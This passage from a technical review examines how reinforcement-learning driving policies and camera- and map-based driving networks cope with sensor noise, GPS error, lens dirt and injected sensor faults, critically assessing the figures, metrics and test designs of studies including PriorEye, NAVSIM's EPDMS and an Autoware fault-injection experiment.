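| 0.10 | 0.50 m | 18° | 2.015 ± 0.337 m |

In Sabaa and Emam's tests, the path error was 18 per cent higher at the training noise level of 0.02 than with clean input, and almost five times as high at 0.05. The sharp rise therefore begins between these two levels, and they tested no intermediate level. They describe performance as unchanged up to the training level and sharply worse only beyond 0.05, but their figures show an earlier decline.

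Good satellite positioning falls inside this gap. Sabaa and Emam cite a lateral accuracy of 0.1 to 0.2 metres for RTK, a form of satellite positioning that uses live corrections from a reference station, and convert it to a σ of about 0.036. They conclude that the sharp decline occurs only with more noise than typical sensors have. But at that σ, the policy's path error could be 0.4 metres or more than a metre. RTK is also much more accurate than the unfiltered GPS in the lane-keeping example, which has half a metre of noise, equivalent to the highest level in this sweep.

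The heading noise may have hurt performance more than the position noise did. Nine degrees is three times the upper end of the 1 to 3 degrees the study cites for IMUs used in cars, whereas 25 centimetres of position noise is quite ordinary. At 5 metres per second, a conventional controller in the same study changes its steering-rate command by 3 radians per second for each metre of offset and by 19 for each radian of heading error. At σ = 0.05, position noise would therefore add about 0.75 radians per second to this controller's command and heading noise about 3, both above the steering's limit of 0.4. The trained network may weigh its inputs differently, which could be tested by raising one kind of noise at a time.

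A path error of 1.5 metres is nearly twice the 0.8-metre margin in the lane-keeping example, so on an ordinary road the car would spend much of its time partly in the next lane. The study counts a run as a failure only when the car is 4.9 metres from the path, a limit chosen for a wide test corridor, so a policy could pass at every noise level and still be unusable on a road. However, the clean figure of 0.314 metres includes the recovery from a start half a metre off the path, on a course only 52 metres long, which makes it a poor measure of how accurately the car would follow a long, straight lane.

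The average at σ = 0.05 comes from five sets of noise on one trained policy and has a standard error of about 0.24 metres. The increase in error from the training noise level to σ = 0.05 is therefore clear for this policy, but the further increase at σ = 0.10 could be chance. Sabaa and Emam also trained ten policies from different random starting points, whose path errors on clean input were similar, averaging 0.336 metres with a standard deviation of 0.036. Their errors may still differ at σ = 0.05, because none of the policies was trained on that much noise.

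The sweep also does not show that noise in training helped, because no policy was trained without it for comparison. Sabaa and Emam suggest that training noise made the policy perform slightly better at σ = 0.01 than with clean input, but the difference is 6 millimetres, less than the spread between runs.

The same policy coped well with other changes. Its path error was 0.197 metres on an unfamiliar lane-change course and 0.189 metres on a chicane, and slopes of up to 3 degrees, not seen in training, made almost no difference. Testing only on new roads and gradients would not have revealed how the policy behaves at σ = 0.05.

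### Lidar noise in recorded city traffic

The policies in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* were trained without added sensor noise, so their design noise level was effectively zero. They drove in a simulator that recreates traffic recorded by Waymo. Each policy received 120 lidar-like distances to obstacles, 12 distances to the edge of the road, the vehicle's speed, steering and heading, and the next ten points on its route.

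The researchers used five training methods designed to limit accidents as well as maximise reward. Reward comes mainly from progress along the route. A separate safety cost rises by 2 at each time step with a collision and by 2 at each step off the road. The researchers trained policies with each method, both with and without an additional network that predicts how many steps remain before the next collision or road departure. When the network is included, the policy receives its prediction together with the sensor readings.

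The table below shows the average results over 1,000 scenarios with clean input. Each cell lists the figure for the ordinary version first, then the figure for the version with the predictor.

| Training method | Reward | Safety cost | Reached destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 76.3 / 67.8 | 2.00 / 1.52 | 88% / 82% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 65.1 / 81.0 | 2.03 / 1.54 | 81% / 90% |
| TRPO-PID | 51.9 / 82.4 | 1.15 / 1.22 | 67% / 92% |
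| OnCRPO | 67.6 / 65.9 | 2.61 / 1.60 | 82% / 83% |
| P3O | 83.8 / 88.7 | 1.96 / 1.25 | 89% / 93% |

The researchers then added Gaussian noise to the lidar distances and ran 500 scenarios at each noise level. The sensor's 50-metre range is scaled from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.01 is half a metre of noise and σ = 0.1 is 5 metres. The ordinary CPO policy's safety cost rose from about 2 to over 10 at relatively low noise levels. With the predictor, the cost stayed below 3 at every level. The researchers plotted reward against noise without listing the values. The versions with the predictor earned more reward than the ordinary ones at low to moderate noise, but their reward also fell when the noise was high enough.

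A safety cost of 10 corresponds to five time steps in a collision or off the road. On clean input, the ordinary CPO policy reached its destination in 88 per cent of scenarios and had an average cost of 2.00, with a standard deviation of 6.38. A minority of scenarios must therefore account for most of the cost, and the increase under noise could come from more crashes or from longer periods off the road after each crash.

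To learn why the predictor helps, the researchers compared the steering and acceleration commands for 100 observations with and without noise. The ordinary CPO policy's commands varied widely when the input was noisy. The predictor reduced their variance by 3.5 percentage points at σ = 0.01 and by 79.7 points at σ = 0.1. Steady commands can still be wrong, since a policy that ignored its lidar would also produce them. The higher rewards at low to moderate noise suggest that these policies were still responding to the traffic. But the predictor reads the same noisy lidar as the policy, so it cannot recover information that the noise has removed.

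On clean input, the protection made the CPO policy more cautious, and it lost about a tenth of its reward and reached its destination less often. With three of the other methods, reward and success rate both rose. The effect also depended on the traffic. In recordings from Boston, the predictor lowered PPO-Lagrangian's success rate from 72 to 66 per cent. The additional network takes an average of 52 milliseconds to run, which the researchers describe as a minimal burden, although a car at 15 metres per second travels 78 centimetres in that time.

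The researchers mention rain and fog as reasons to test lidar noise, but Gaussian noise imitates both poorly. Raindrops can produce false echoes close to the car, and fog can hide distant objects completely. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to test more realistic corruption.

### A highway policy at seven times its training noise

An earlier experiment tested noise much further above the training level, with more optimistic results. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Decision-Making without Reliance on Labeled Driving Data*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2020) at Tsinghua University in Beijing trained policies to drive on a simulated two-lane highway. One network chooses whether to stay in the lane, move left or move right, and other networks then control the steering and acceleration for that manoeuvre. The system updates 40 times a second.

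At every update during training, the simulator added to most inputs an error drawn uniformly between a negative and a positive limit. For the test, Duan and colleagues multiplied all these limits by a number M. They repeated the test with ten separately trained policies and concluded from the average reward that noise had little effect up to M = 7.

| Input | Noise in training | Noise at M = 7 |
|---|---|---|
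| Distance to a lane line | ±0.05 m | ±0.35 m |
| Heading relative to the road | ±0.5° | ±3.5° |
| Own speed | ±0.5 km/h | ±3.5 km/h |
| Distance to a nearby car | ±1 m | ±7 m |
| Speed of a nearby car | ±1 km/h | ±7 km/h |
| Which lane the car is in | none | none |

Duan and colleagues add that current sensors can usually stay within these limits. They infer that the policies could transfer to real cars to some extent, though they say training with the real car's noise would be better. Their inference has some support, since a lane camera with an error of 10 centimetres, like the one in the lane-keeping example, would stay within ±0.35 metres nearly all the time. If a car measures its distance to the lane lines by camera, the simulated error is realistic in size, or even larger than the real error.

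The timing of the error is much less realistic. A uniform error of ±0.35 metres has a standard deviation of 0.35/√3, or 0.20 metres. The simulator draws a new error 40 times a second, so the average error over one second has a standard deviation of 0.20/√40, or about 3 centimetres. The car's inertia smooths out most of the jitter in the steering, so the policy does not need to calculate this average.

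Suppose instead that the error fades slowly, so that the correlation between two readings t seconds apart is e^(−t/τ), with a time constant τ of 5 seconds. Each reading still has a standard deviation of 0.20 metres. For an average over a period T, the variance is now the single-reading variance multiplied by

2(τ/T)² (T/τ − 1 + e^(−T/τ))

For T = 1 second, this factor is 0.94. The average error over one second is then 0.19 metres, about six times as large as with independent readings, although the individual errors would look just as noisy. A policy that steers towards the measured centre of the lane would follow this average error, because the individual errors would not cancel out in time.

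GPS errors often behave more like this second case, as multipath errors do when a car waits beside a building. They can also be much larger than 0.35 metres, as the drift measured during outages showed. The result at M = 7 is not evidence of how the policy would respond to such errors.

Another limit is that the policy always knows which lane it is in and receives the correct speed limits for both lanes, even at M = 7 (last row of the table). A position error of a few metres can place a car in the wrong lane on the map. The car might then prepare to move left when already in the left lane, or apply the adjacent lane's speed limit. A larger M would never produce this situation, because it multiplies only the other errors.

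Average reward is a weak measure of safety here, as it usually is. The policy that chooses the manoeuvre earns 1 point per step in the fast lane, half a point per step in the slow lane and 200 points for reaching the destination. A collision earns nothing and ends the run, so a policy that crashes loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards.

In *Integrated Decision and Control* (2021), Guan, Ren and colleagues tested a later Tsinghua system in a real car with RTK positioning, which drove through a real junction with simulated traffic and signals. The car made one left turn without added noise and one at each of six levels of added Gaussian noise. Up to the third level, the steering, acceleration and sideways motion hardly changed. At higher levels, the steering swung more widely and made the car sway, but the researchers judged its movements to be within reasonable limits.

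At the highest noise level, the noise in the car's offset from its path had a standard deviation of 0.10 metres, half that of the simulated highway test at M = 7. The heading noise was only a tenth of a degree. A safety check also adjusted any action expected to cause a collision within the next five steps. The experiment is useful evidence that a trained policy can control a real car despite small, rapidly changing errors, but it cannot confirm the tolerance found at M = 7. The added noise was again independent from moment to moment.

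### Remedies and their cost on clean input

Rodić tested training with noise and adding memory to the network, separately and together. The simulated highway task rewards a car for keeping up its speed without collisions. An ordinary PPO policy earned about 30 points per run with clean input and about 10 at the highest noise level, σ = 0.5. A policy trained with noise earned more than 18 at that level, and one that also had memory earned slightly more.

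Training noise does not always reduce performance on clean input. When Rodić trained policies with six amounts of noise and tested them without noise, a moderate level of 0.1 gave the best results, better than training with no noise. Each result came from only three policies, so the difference may be partly due to chance. But noise can also stop a network from relying on tiny input differences that are useful only in training, an effect the one-correction example leaves out.

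Training with noise may have increased path error on clean input in Sabaa and Emam's study. Their full training schedule, which includes the noisy phase, produced a path error of 0.379 metres on clean input, while three shorter schedules without that phase produced errors of 0.312 to 0.332 metres. The full schedule also trained the policy to save energy, so the noise may not be responsible for the difference.

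The memory in Rodić's policies is an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one step to the next. It lets a policy combine several readings to reduce independent noise, as a filter does. On the highway, the policy with memory earned 4.9 points less reward than the ordinary policy at σ = 0.1 and 6.3 points less at σ = 0.2, but 2.1, 4.2 and 3.6 points more at the next three levels. The paired statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation for any of these differences.

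Memory lowered the score on clean input much more in a simpler task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The ordinary policy scored nearly 500 points without noise, and adding memory reduced that by 229, but at σ = 0.5 memory raised the score by 132. Part of the loss on clean input may come from training rather than memory itself, because a policy with memory has more to learn and Rodić trained every type of policy for the same 100,000 steps. The thesis leaves it unclear whether memory is worth adding to a policy that already trains with noise. The combination ranked highest on the highway, but Rodić concludes that noise training alone is preferable.

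Independent noise is the easiest kind for a network with memory to handle, but the network cannot detect a constant offset however many past readings it stores. Memory could help when the offset first appears. A car cannot move two metres sideways in a tenth of a second, so a network that stores the previous reading could learn to discount such a jump. It would need to train on jumps like this, because independent Gaussian noise cannot teach it that one wrong reading is likely to be followed by another.

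Training on longer faults addresses this more directly. Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, using a simulated robot in a maze 10 metres wide. At the start of each run, the simulator places a rectangle somewhere in the maze. When the robot enters the rectangle, the simulator either blacks out its camera image or adds noise of up to 5 metres to its lidar distances, and the fault lasts until the robot leaves.

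Policies that had trained with these faults navigated better when the faults occurred, but generally did worse when all the sensors worked. DreamerV3, which learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict what will happen next, coped best overall. Such a model can guide a robot through a brief blackout, much as dead reckoning guides a car through a short tunnel. The lidar robot always received its exact distance and direction to the goal, an advantage that a car without GPS would lack. Wisniewski and colleagues also note disagreement in the field, with some earlier research finding that ordinary training produced more robust policies than training against deliberately chosen disturbances.

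For road vehicles, developers can build persistent errors into the simulator without modelling the physics of each sensor. A simple version generates each new error from the previous one:

new error = a × old error + √(1 − a²) × σ × ε

where ε is a fresh random number with a standard deviation of 1. If a is 0, the errors are independent. With ten readings a second and a equal to 0.98, they fade with a time constant of about 5 seconds, while their standard deviation stays at σ. The simulator can also report a nearby car late, lose it for a second or two, or insert one that does not exist and keep it there for several updates. All this needs little computing power, which is important when training takes millions of steps.

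In highway simulations, policies trained on such errors avoid more collisions under late detections and lasting measurement errors than policies trained on perfect data or independent noise. The error-trained policies drive a little more cautiously and leave larger gaps, which costs them some performance when the sensors are perfect. A policy trained on perfect data tends to overreact to errors absent from its training. When a real or falsely detected car suddenly appears ahead, it may swerve hard enough to hit the barrier.

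Training on independent noise reduces this overreaction, but it can also teach the policy to avoid strong responses, because these usually lose reward when readings jump at every update. In some simulated emergencies, policies trained this way have crashed more often than those trained on perfect data, probably because they braked or steered too gently.

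## Camera and map-based driving networks under corrupted input

The reward-trained policies above received at most a few hundred numbers at each step, and testers could add noise to each number. An end-to-end network that plans a path from camera images receives millions of pixel values, and real damage affects some parts of an image more than others. For example, mud covers one corner and leaves the rest sharp, while fog hides distant cars before near ones. Most of these networks learn by imitating recorded human driving, so how well they handle dirty lenses or bad weather depends on what the recordings contain.

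### How testers corrupt images and lidar scans

Testers usually start from clean recordings and corrupt them with software, which gives them the same scene with and without the fault. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies this method to ten clips of about four seconds each, filmed from inside a car in Michigan. It applies twelve types of corruption at five severity levels, producing 600 corrupted clips. The corruptions cover weather (fog, rain, snow), optics (blur, an obstructed lens) and the sensor and its software (noise, wrong exposure, heavy compression).

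Dirt on a lens is one of the simplest faults to imitate. The software blends a picture of the dirt into each frame:

new pixel = (1 − α) × scene + α × dirt

With α at 0.9, only a tenth of the scene's contrast remains in that part of the image.

The severity levels in DRIVE-C run from 0.08 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale has no physical unit, so level 3 fog and level 3 blur may not be equally dangerous. Aher also gives each clip a sensor health score that falls steadily as severity increases. Because the software calculates this score from the type and severity of the corruption, the fall is not evidence of how well a network would perceive the scene. The collection contains only camera footage and does not measure driving.

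*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) describes a test that applies fog, snow, rain, motion blur and brightness changes to both camera and lidar data at three severity levels, then scores the path that a network predicts. Darkness affects only the cameras, because a lidar supplies its own light.

### The EPDMS driving score

Many recent tests of such networks use NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives in real traffic. Its second version scores each planned path with the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define it as a product of penalties multiplied by a weighted average:

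EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

The four penalties cover at-fault collisions (NC), leaving the drivable area (DAC), driving in the wrong direction (DDC) and traffic-light violations (TLC). The average covers progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two measures of comfort (HC and EC). Each term lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the score by 100. If the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, the violation does not lower the score.

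A path that leaves the drivable area scores 0, however well it does on other measures. A path that fails only on lane keeping scores 87.5, although drifting over a lane line can be just as dangerous when another car is alongside. A plan to stand still would score about 69 if it got full marks on everything except progress.

In the first stage of the test, the network plans four seconds of driving from a real image, and the software calculates where the car would end up. In the second stage, the network plans again from artificial images of the scene four seconds later, showing the view from positions up to 2 metres to either side of the human driver's path. The software gives the most weight to images from positions close to the calculated end point, then multiplies the scores of the two stages.

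This is a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The second stage tests whether a network can recover from a position the human driver never occupied. But all the artificial images exist before the test begins, so, according to *LaWanle* (2026), a network never has to respond to a view that its own plan produced. Small errors, such as those caused by a dirty lens, therefore have little chance to build up over many frames.

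Cao and colleagues compared a reduced version of the score with closed-loop results for 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.89, against 0.83 for a single-stage test. This strongly supports the method on clean data. However, these planners received the true positions of surrounding traffic instead of camera images, so the comparison does not show whether the score still predicts closed-loop driving when the images are damaged.

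Purely open-loop tests can make the loss of all camera input look mild. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports that replacing every camera view with a blank image raised a network's average distance from the human driver's path from 0.59 to 2.76 metres, and its collision rate from 0.09 to 1.83 per cent. A car driving on blank images would crash before long, but on recorded data the network can still do passably by continuing the car's present motion, which is often what the human driver did.

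### PriorEye and its stored street images

*PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) gives driving networks prior information about the road ahead, much like a driver's memory of a stop sign that snow has hidden. The software collects Google Street View images every 5 metres along each lane and converts them into compact numerical descriptions. As the car drives, the network receives live camera images and the 20 descriptions that cover roughly the next 100 metres of the route.

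Five kinds of dirt, photographed on a real camera, were overlaid on the live images. The table shows one network's EPDMS for each kind, with the change from its score on clean images in brackets.

| Fault on the live cameras | Without stored images | With stored images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Light mud | 42.3 (−5.8%) | 47.9 (−1.4%) |
| Handprints | 40.3 (−10.2%) | 45.4 (−6.6%) |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 (−10.9%) | 45.1 (−7.2%) |
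| Frost | 34.6 (−22.9%) | 38.1 (−21.6%) |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 (−53.2%) | 32.8 (−32.5%) |

The stored images reduced the average loss in score from 20.6 to 13.9 per cent. They helped most under heavy mud and barely helped under frost. Even with them, heavy mud removed a third of the score, which is unsurprising because a stored image of a crossing doesn't show who is on it now.

Stored images can also be wrong, so *PriorEye* has a second memory, a fixed set of learned values that do not depend on location. The network can use these values when the stored images do not match the scene. To test this, Yeon and colleagues replaced the image descriptions with those from a random place 500 metres away, and separately gave correct images the wrong coordinates. They did not corrupt the live camera input in either test.

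| Fault in the stored data | Image memory only | Both memories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 48.6 |
| Wrong images | 38.5 (−19.6%) | 45.3 (−6.8%) |
| Wrong coordinates | 45.2 (−5.6%) | 46.6 (−4.1%) |
| Both wrong | 39.0 (−18.6%) | 45.4 (−6.6%) |

The plain network, which has no stored images, scores 44.9. With only the image memory, wrong images therefore made the driving worse than having no images. The second memory prevented this, but the resulting score of 45.3 is barely above the plain network's, so the 6.8 per cent drop removes nearly all the benefit of the stored images. A fallback should behave this way, though it gives no extra protection if the live cameras are also dirty.

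The software depends on the car's sensors to find the right stored images, although the images themselves do not. It looks up the car's current lane, follows the lane map ahead according to the instruction to turn or go straight, and fetches the images along that route. Yeon and colleagues state that retrieval relies solely on the vehicle's location. They do not specify GPS as the source, and an accurate position from lidar matching would also work. In a car that gets its position mainly from GPS, a GPS error would make the software fetch the wrong images.

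The harm a realistic position error would do is uncertain. An error of 5 metres along the road shifts the selection by one image, which the network probably tolerates, since Street View images are often misplaced. An error that puts the car on a parallel road could do more harm. When the network received images from 500 metres away, which clash with what the cameras show, it moved 97 per cent of its attention to the second memory. Images from the next street might look plausible enough for the network to keep using them.

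Another result in the paper suggests that stored images help much more when they are chosen along the intended route than when they are simply the nearest. On a separate set of scenes, a simpler network scored 81.7 without stored images, 82.1 with the nearest images and 84.4 with images chosen along the route. Nearby images from the wrong branch of a junction would presumably help little.

### From sensor dropout to weighting each region

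*PriorEye* adds a source of information that live camera faults cannot affect. A car with both cameras and lidar already has some redundancy, provided the network has learned to drive when either is missing. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (Liu, Siravuru and colleagues, 2017) proposed sensor dropout, which switches off a random selection of sensors during training but always leaves at least one on. The policy drove in a racing simulator using camera images, laser scans and a group of readings that included simulated GPS.

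Mild Gaussian noise reduced this policy's score by about 10 per cent and the comparison system's by about 52 per cent. The comparison system consisted of three single-sensor policies and a program that chose between them, so the gap combines the effect of dropout with the effect of using all the sensors at once. The track had no other cars or obstacles.

Dropout treats each sensor as entirely on or off. If mud covers a fifth of the image, switching the camera off discards the other four fifths, perhaps including the traffic light. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the reliability of each region of each sensor's view.

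Their training software damages clean camera images and lidar scans, and records how badly it has damaged each region on a scale M from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed). One network per sensor learns to report an uncertainty V for every region, with this target:

V for the damaged input = V for the clean input × e^(αM)

For most outputs α is 3, so a destroyed region should receive about 20 times its usual uncertainty. The system then multiplies the information from each region by e^(−ηV), where η is a learned positive number. If η were 0.1, a region with an uncertainty of 1 would keep 90 per cent of its weight, and one with an uncertainty of 20 would keep only 14 per cent. A second factor divides the overall weight between the camera and the lidar, and each sensor gets between 15 and 85 per cent.

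In a closed-loop test, the system drove 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres in the CARLA simulator, with one randomly chosen fault per damaged sensor in every frame. The table shows the driving score, which is route completion reduced by penalties for infractions. TransFuser is an established network that combines camera and lidar without estimating their reliability.

| Damaged sensor | TransFuser | Reliability weighting |
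|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 42.6 ± 5.9 |
| Lidar only | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 44.9 ± 5.4 |
| Both | 24.5 ± 7.0 | 38.2 ± 6.1 |

The figures are averages and standard deviations over only three runs. Each single-sensor gain is less than twice its standard error and could by itself be due to chance, although all three comparisons favour the new method. Infractions also remained common. With only the camera damaged, the system completed 91 per cent of the route distance, but its average infraction multiplier was 0.51, lower than the value that a single collision with another vehicle would usually produce.

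Tao and colleagues do not list scores for undamaged sensors beside these, so the table does not show how much each fault reduced performance. It also omits an obvious alternative, which is to switch off the damaged sensor and drive with the healthy one. The camera-only network appears only with a damaged camera, where it scored 18.4, and the lidar-only network only with a damaged lidar, where it scored 16.8. A lidar-only car would run red lights, but a camera-only car with clean images might have done rather well against the system with a damaged lidar.

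The test used new routes and random draws, but the same catalogue of eight camera and five lidar faults as in training. In a separate test with generic damage patterns, region weighting still reduced the error in the planned path. With about half of both inputs damaged, the median error was around 1.3 metres without any weighting and 0.3 metres with it.

The reliability estimate can miss some kinds of corruption. A shift in the camera's colours raised the estimated uncertainty by only a tenth, and nobody has yet checked whether the shift affects the driving. When a sensor fails completely, the estimate no longer shows which regions are reliable, and Tao and colleagues recommend an external health signal or a fallback policy. Such a signal may be hard to get from the images alone. Aher trained a baseline network to estimate camera health, and its estimates tracked the severity of motion blur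 and underexposure well, but for sensor noise their correlation with the true label was −0.16.

### How closely synthetic faults resemble real ones

Some synthetic faults are plausibly realistic. The dirt in the *PriorEye* test came from photographs of a real camera. Yeon and colleagues also show a frame from a real winter drive in which snow on the camera hides a stop sign, which shows that severe blockage also happens in real driving. The CARLA test keeps one fault in place for a whole route, which imitates mud much better than generating new noise for every frame.

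Tao and colleagues acknowledge that real faults may differ from theirs in texture, duration and how they spread across the image. A real water droplet, for example, bends the light behind it and moves with the wind, which a fixed overlay does not reproduce. Tests on the NAVSIM benchmark cannot show how well artificial faults match real ones, because Cao and colleagues removed scenes with real droplets or lens flare before creating the artificial images, leaving only synthetic dirt in the tests.

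Real conditions also tend to combine several effects. For the night clips in DRIVE-C, Aher used a 1/40-second shutter time, during which a car at 15 metres per second moves about 37 centimetres. Real darkness therefore adds motion blur as well as noise, whereas the synthetic low-light corruption only darkens a daytime frame and adds noise. Rain lengthens braking distances and changes how other people drive, and drawing streaks on a dry-weather recording reproduces neither effect.

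Synthetic corruption is useful for comparing networks and finding weaknesses. A network that fails under a plausible mud overlay has a problem worth fixing, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is robust. The percentages from these tests are not estimates of how often a car would fail in real fog or glare. US investigators have examined Tesla's driving software after crashes linked to those conditions.

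### When a position error misplaces the map

A misaligned stored map can cause errors even when the camera images are clean. *D2HDMap* (Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that maps its surroundings from camera images while driving. The network also receives stored lane centre lines as a hint, which the software aligns using the car's estimated position and heading. The researchers, at Nissan, added Gaussian errors to both estimates, with standard deviations of up to 2 metres and 5 degrees.

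The effect of a heading error grows with distance from the car. A 2.5-degree error shifts a point 30 metres ahead by 1.3 metres to the side, enough to put a lane line near the middle of a lane.

The network's accuracy without position errors was 44.8 points. Over the 11 combinations of position and heading error, a network trained without such errors lost 14.2 points on average and 19.4 at worst. Training with the errors cut these losses to 10.3 and 13.1 points, and it helped most when the errors were large. With half a metre of position error and no heading error, however, the network trained with errors scored slightly lower than the other, at 38.8 against 39.1. This was the only exception in the results, although the paper says that the training helped under every error.

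Leaving out the stored lines might have worked even better. A network trained with stored lines but tested without them scored 37.8. Even after training with errors, the network with misplaced lines beat that score in only one of the 11 combinations. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the position errors also misplaced the network's record of its own earlier detections. It still suggests that a car should ignore its map when its position is uncertain, much as the second memory in *PriorEye* lets a network ignore images that do not fit.

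These points are for mean average precision (mAP), a measure of map accuracy, and the experiment does not test driving. mAP is higher when a network finds more of the real road features and predicts fewer false ones. A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the true line is within a threshold. Shon and colleagues average the results over thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, and over lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings.

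A gain in mAP may therefore have little to do with safety. A lane line 0.9 metres out of place passes two of the three thresholds but exceeds the 0.8-metre margin in the lane-keeping example. A missed boundary 25 metres behind the car lowers the score without endangering anyone. A planner might also follow the lane detected in the camera image and use the map only for the road ahead, which would make the same map error matter less. To measure the effect on safety, testers would have to connect the map to a planner and count lane departures and collisions.

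### The missing closed-loop test of GPS error

No closed-loop study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the GPS error in the position or route input of an end-to-end driving network for cars. The tests on UniAD described earlier were open-loop. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* presents a correction method that adjusts the driving network by comparing the position the network predicted a moment earlier with the car's observed position. On a real road, a GPS error could corrupt the observed position, and the method would then adjust the network towards the error.

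Indirect evidence on how much the route input matters is mixed. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, gave TransFuser random or wrong instructions, such as "turn left" where the route went straight. Its NAVSIM score hardly changed, and it improved slightly with no instructions. A network that ignores its route input would easily pass a test of route errors but fail to reach the passengers' destination.

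In closed-loop tests, route input seems to matter more. CARLA gives a network a target point on the route ahead. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that one popular test chose these points differently from the training data. Matching the two raised UniAD's driving score from 19.8 to 26.1 and that of VAD, a similar network, from 52.5 to 59.3. This suggests that a target point placed differently than in training can disturb the driving, although the mismatch was not a GPS error and also affected the driving instructions.

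The nearest direct test used a pavement robot. In *WayTrace* (2026), the robot's position estimate drifted by 2, 5 or 7 metres (root mean square). A system that draws its path in the camera image reached its goal in 83.3 per cent of runs without drift and in 63.3 per cent at 7 metres. Two systems that steer by satellite waypoints fell to 23.3 and 10.0 per cent. The camera kept the first system on the pavement because a position error does not change where the pavement appears in the image. The system still failed more often as the drift grew, perhaps because the image does not show which corner to turn at.

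A car might similarly hold its lane but miss its exit, though it moves much faster and shares the road with other traffic. Tools to test this already exist. In *DriveE2E*, the network drives in CARLA using camera images, GPS coordinates and a list of route points. A tester could add a slow drift to the coordinates, leave the images unchanged and record whether the car changes lane into a vehicle that is clearly visible in the images.

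## Sensor faults injected into the Autoware driving software

*Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* reports a closed-loop test of sensor faults, including GPS faults, in Autoware, an open-source modular driving system. The researchers connected Autoware to the CARLA simulator and altered the sensor data that CARLA sent to it. Autoware drove a simulated van through a town while its lidar, its GPS or one of its motion sensors failed. The van completed every run with a GPS fault and crashed in every run in which the lidar stopped sending data. The GPS result depends on what else the van could use to find its position, so it doesn't show that losing GPS is harmless in general.

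### How Autoware keeps track of its position

Operators have used Autoware in shuttles and delivery robots, mainly in Japan and Europe. Autoware's *Localization*, part of the documentation for the current version, describes a loop with four steps:

1. One program combines the turning rate from the gyroscope with the vehicle's measured speed.
2. A Kalman filter uses both to predict the vehicle's position and heading.
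3. A lidar matcher starts from this prediction, then shifts and turns the latest scan until it fits the stored map as well as possible.
4. The filter corrects its prediction with the matched position.

The matcher uses a method called the normal distributions transform (NDT). It divides the stored map into small cubes and describes the points in each cube by their mean μ and covariance C. To test a candidate position, it places the points x of the new scan on the map and adds up a score, which in its simplest form is

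score = Σ exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ))

Each point adds nearly 1 to the score if it lands where the map has a wall or kerb, and almost nothing otherwise. According to TIER IV's *Pose Estimator*, an older design note from a company that develops Autoware, the matcher sends no position if the best score is below a threshold, so that the filter does not use a bad match. Lidars usually deliver 10 to 20 scans a second, so as long as the matches succeed, the filter relies on the gyroscope and the speed for only about a tenth of a second at a time.

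### The route and the faults

The van drove through Town10, one of CARLA's city maps, with lidar, GNSS and an IMU. The camera did not work in the version of Autoware that the researchers used, so the van ignored traffic lights, and the researchers added stop signs to its map. Each fault began when the van reached one of five points on the route:

- the straight road at the start
- a stop sign with crossing traffic
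- a right turn at a T-junction
- a crossing where a pedestrian steps out from the right
- a final junction where the van must give way to the right

The researchers tested two types of fault. In a silent failure the sensor stops sending data, and in severe noise it keeps sending data with large Gaussian errors. They applied both to the lidar, the GNSS receiver and three outputs of the IMU: the gyroscope, the accelerometer and the estimated orientation. They tested each fault type on each of these five targets from five starting points, for a total of 50 runs. Each run had one fault, which lasted until the end of the run. The van also completed all 25 runs with normal noise, which shows that the injection software did not disturb the driving.

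| Target | Normal noise | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | up to 2% of the distance | 2% to 10% of the distance |
| Gyroscope | up to 5% of the turning rate | 5% to 50% of the turning rate |
| Accelerometer | up to 5% of the acceleration | 5% to 50% of the acceleration |
| Orientation | up to 0.6° | 11.5° |
| GNSS position | 2 m | 10 m or 20 m |

The GNSS row has two values because the paper converts the same setting, 0.0002 degrees, to about 10 metres in the text and 20 metres in a table. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so 0.0002 degrees is about 22 metres and the table is closer. The gyroscope noise is a percentage of the turning rate, so it nearly vanishes on straight roads and is largest in bends. Two noise levels per sensor are too few to show how the failure rate changes with noise.

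It is also unclear what silence meant for the IMU. The master's report on the same experiments, *Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles* (Matos, 2025), describes it in one place as empty or constant values and in another as a complete stop in messages. The published article mentions only the complete stop. A single IMU message carries the turning rate, the acceleration and the orientation, so if the messages stopped, all three were lost together and the 15 silent IMU runs tested one fault rather than three.

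### Outcomes for each sensor

The researchers counted a fault as tolerated only if the van completed the route without incident. If the van did not arrive within three minutes but did not hit anything or leave its lane or route, they recorded a timeout, which they classed as a safe failure.

| Target | Five runs with silence | Five runs with severe noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 5 collisions | 5 timeouts |
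| Gyroscope | 5 completed | 3 collisions, 1 departure from lane or route, 1 timeout |
| Accelerometer | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Orientation | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| GNSS position | 5 completed | 5 completed |

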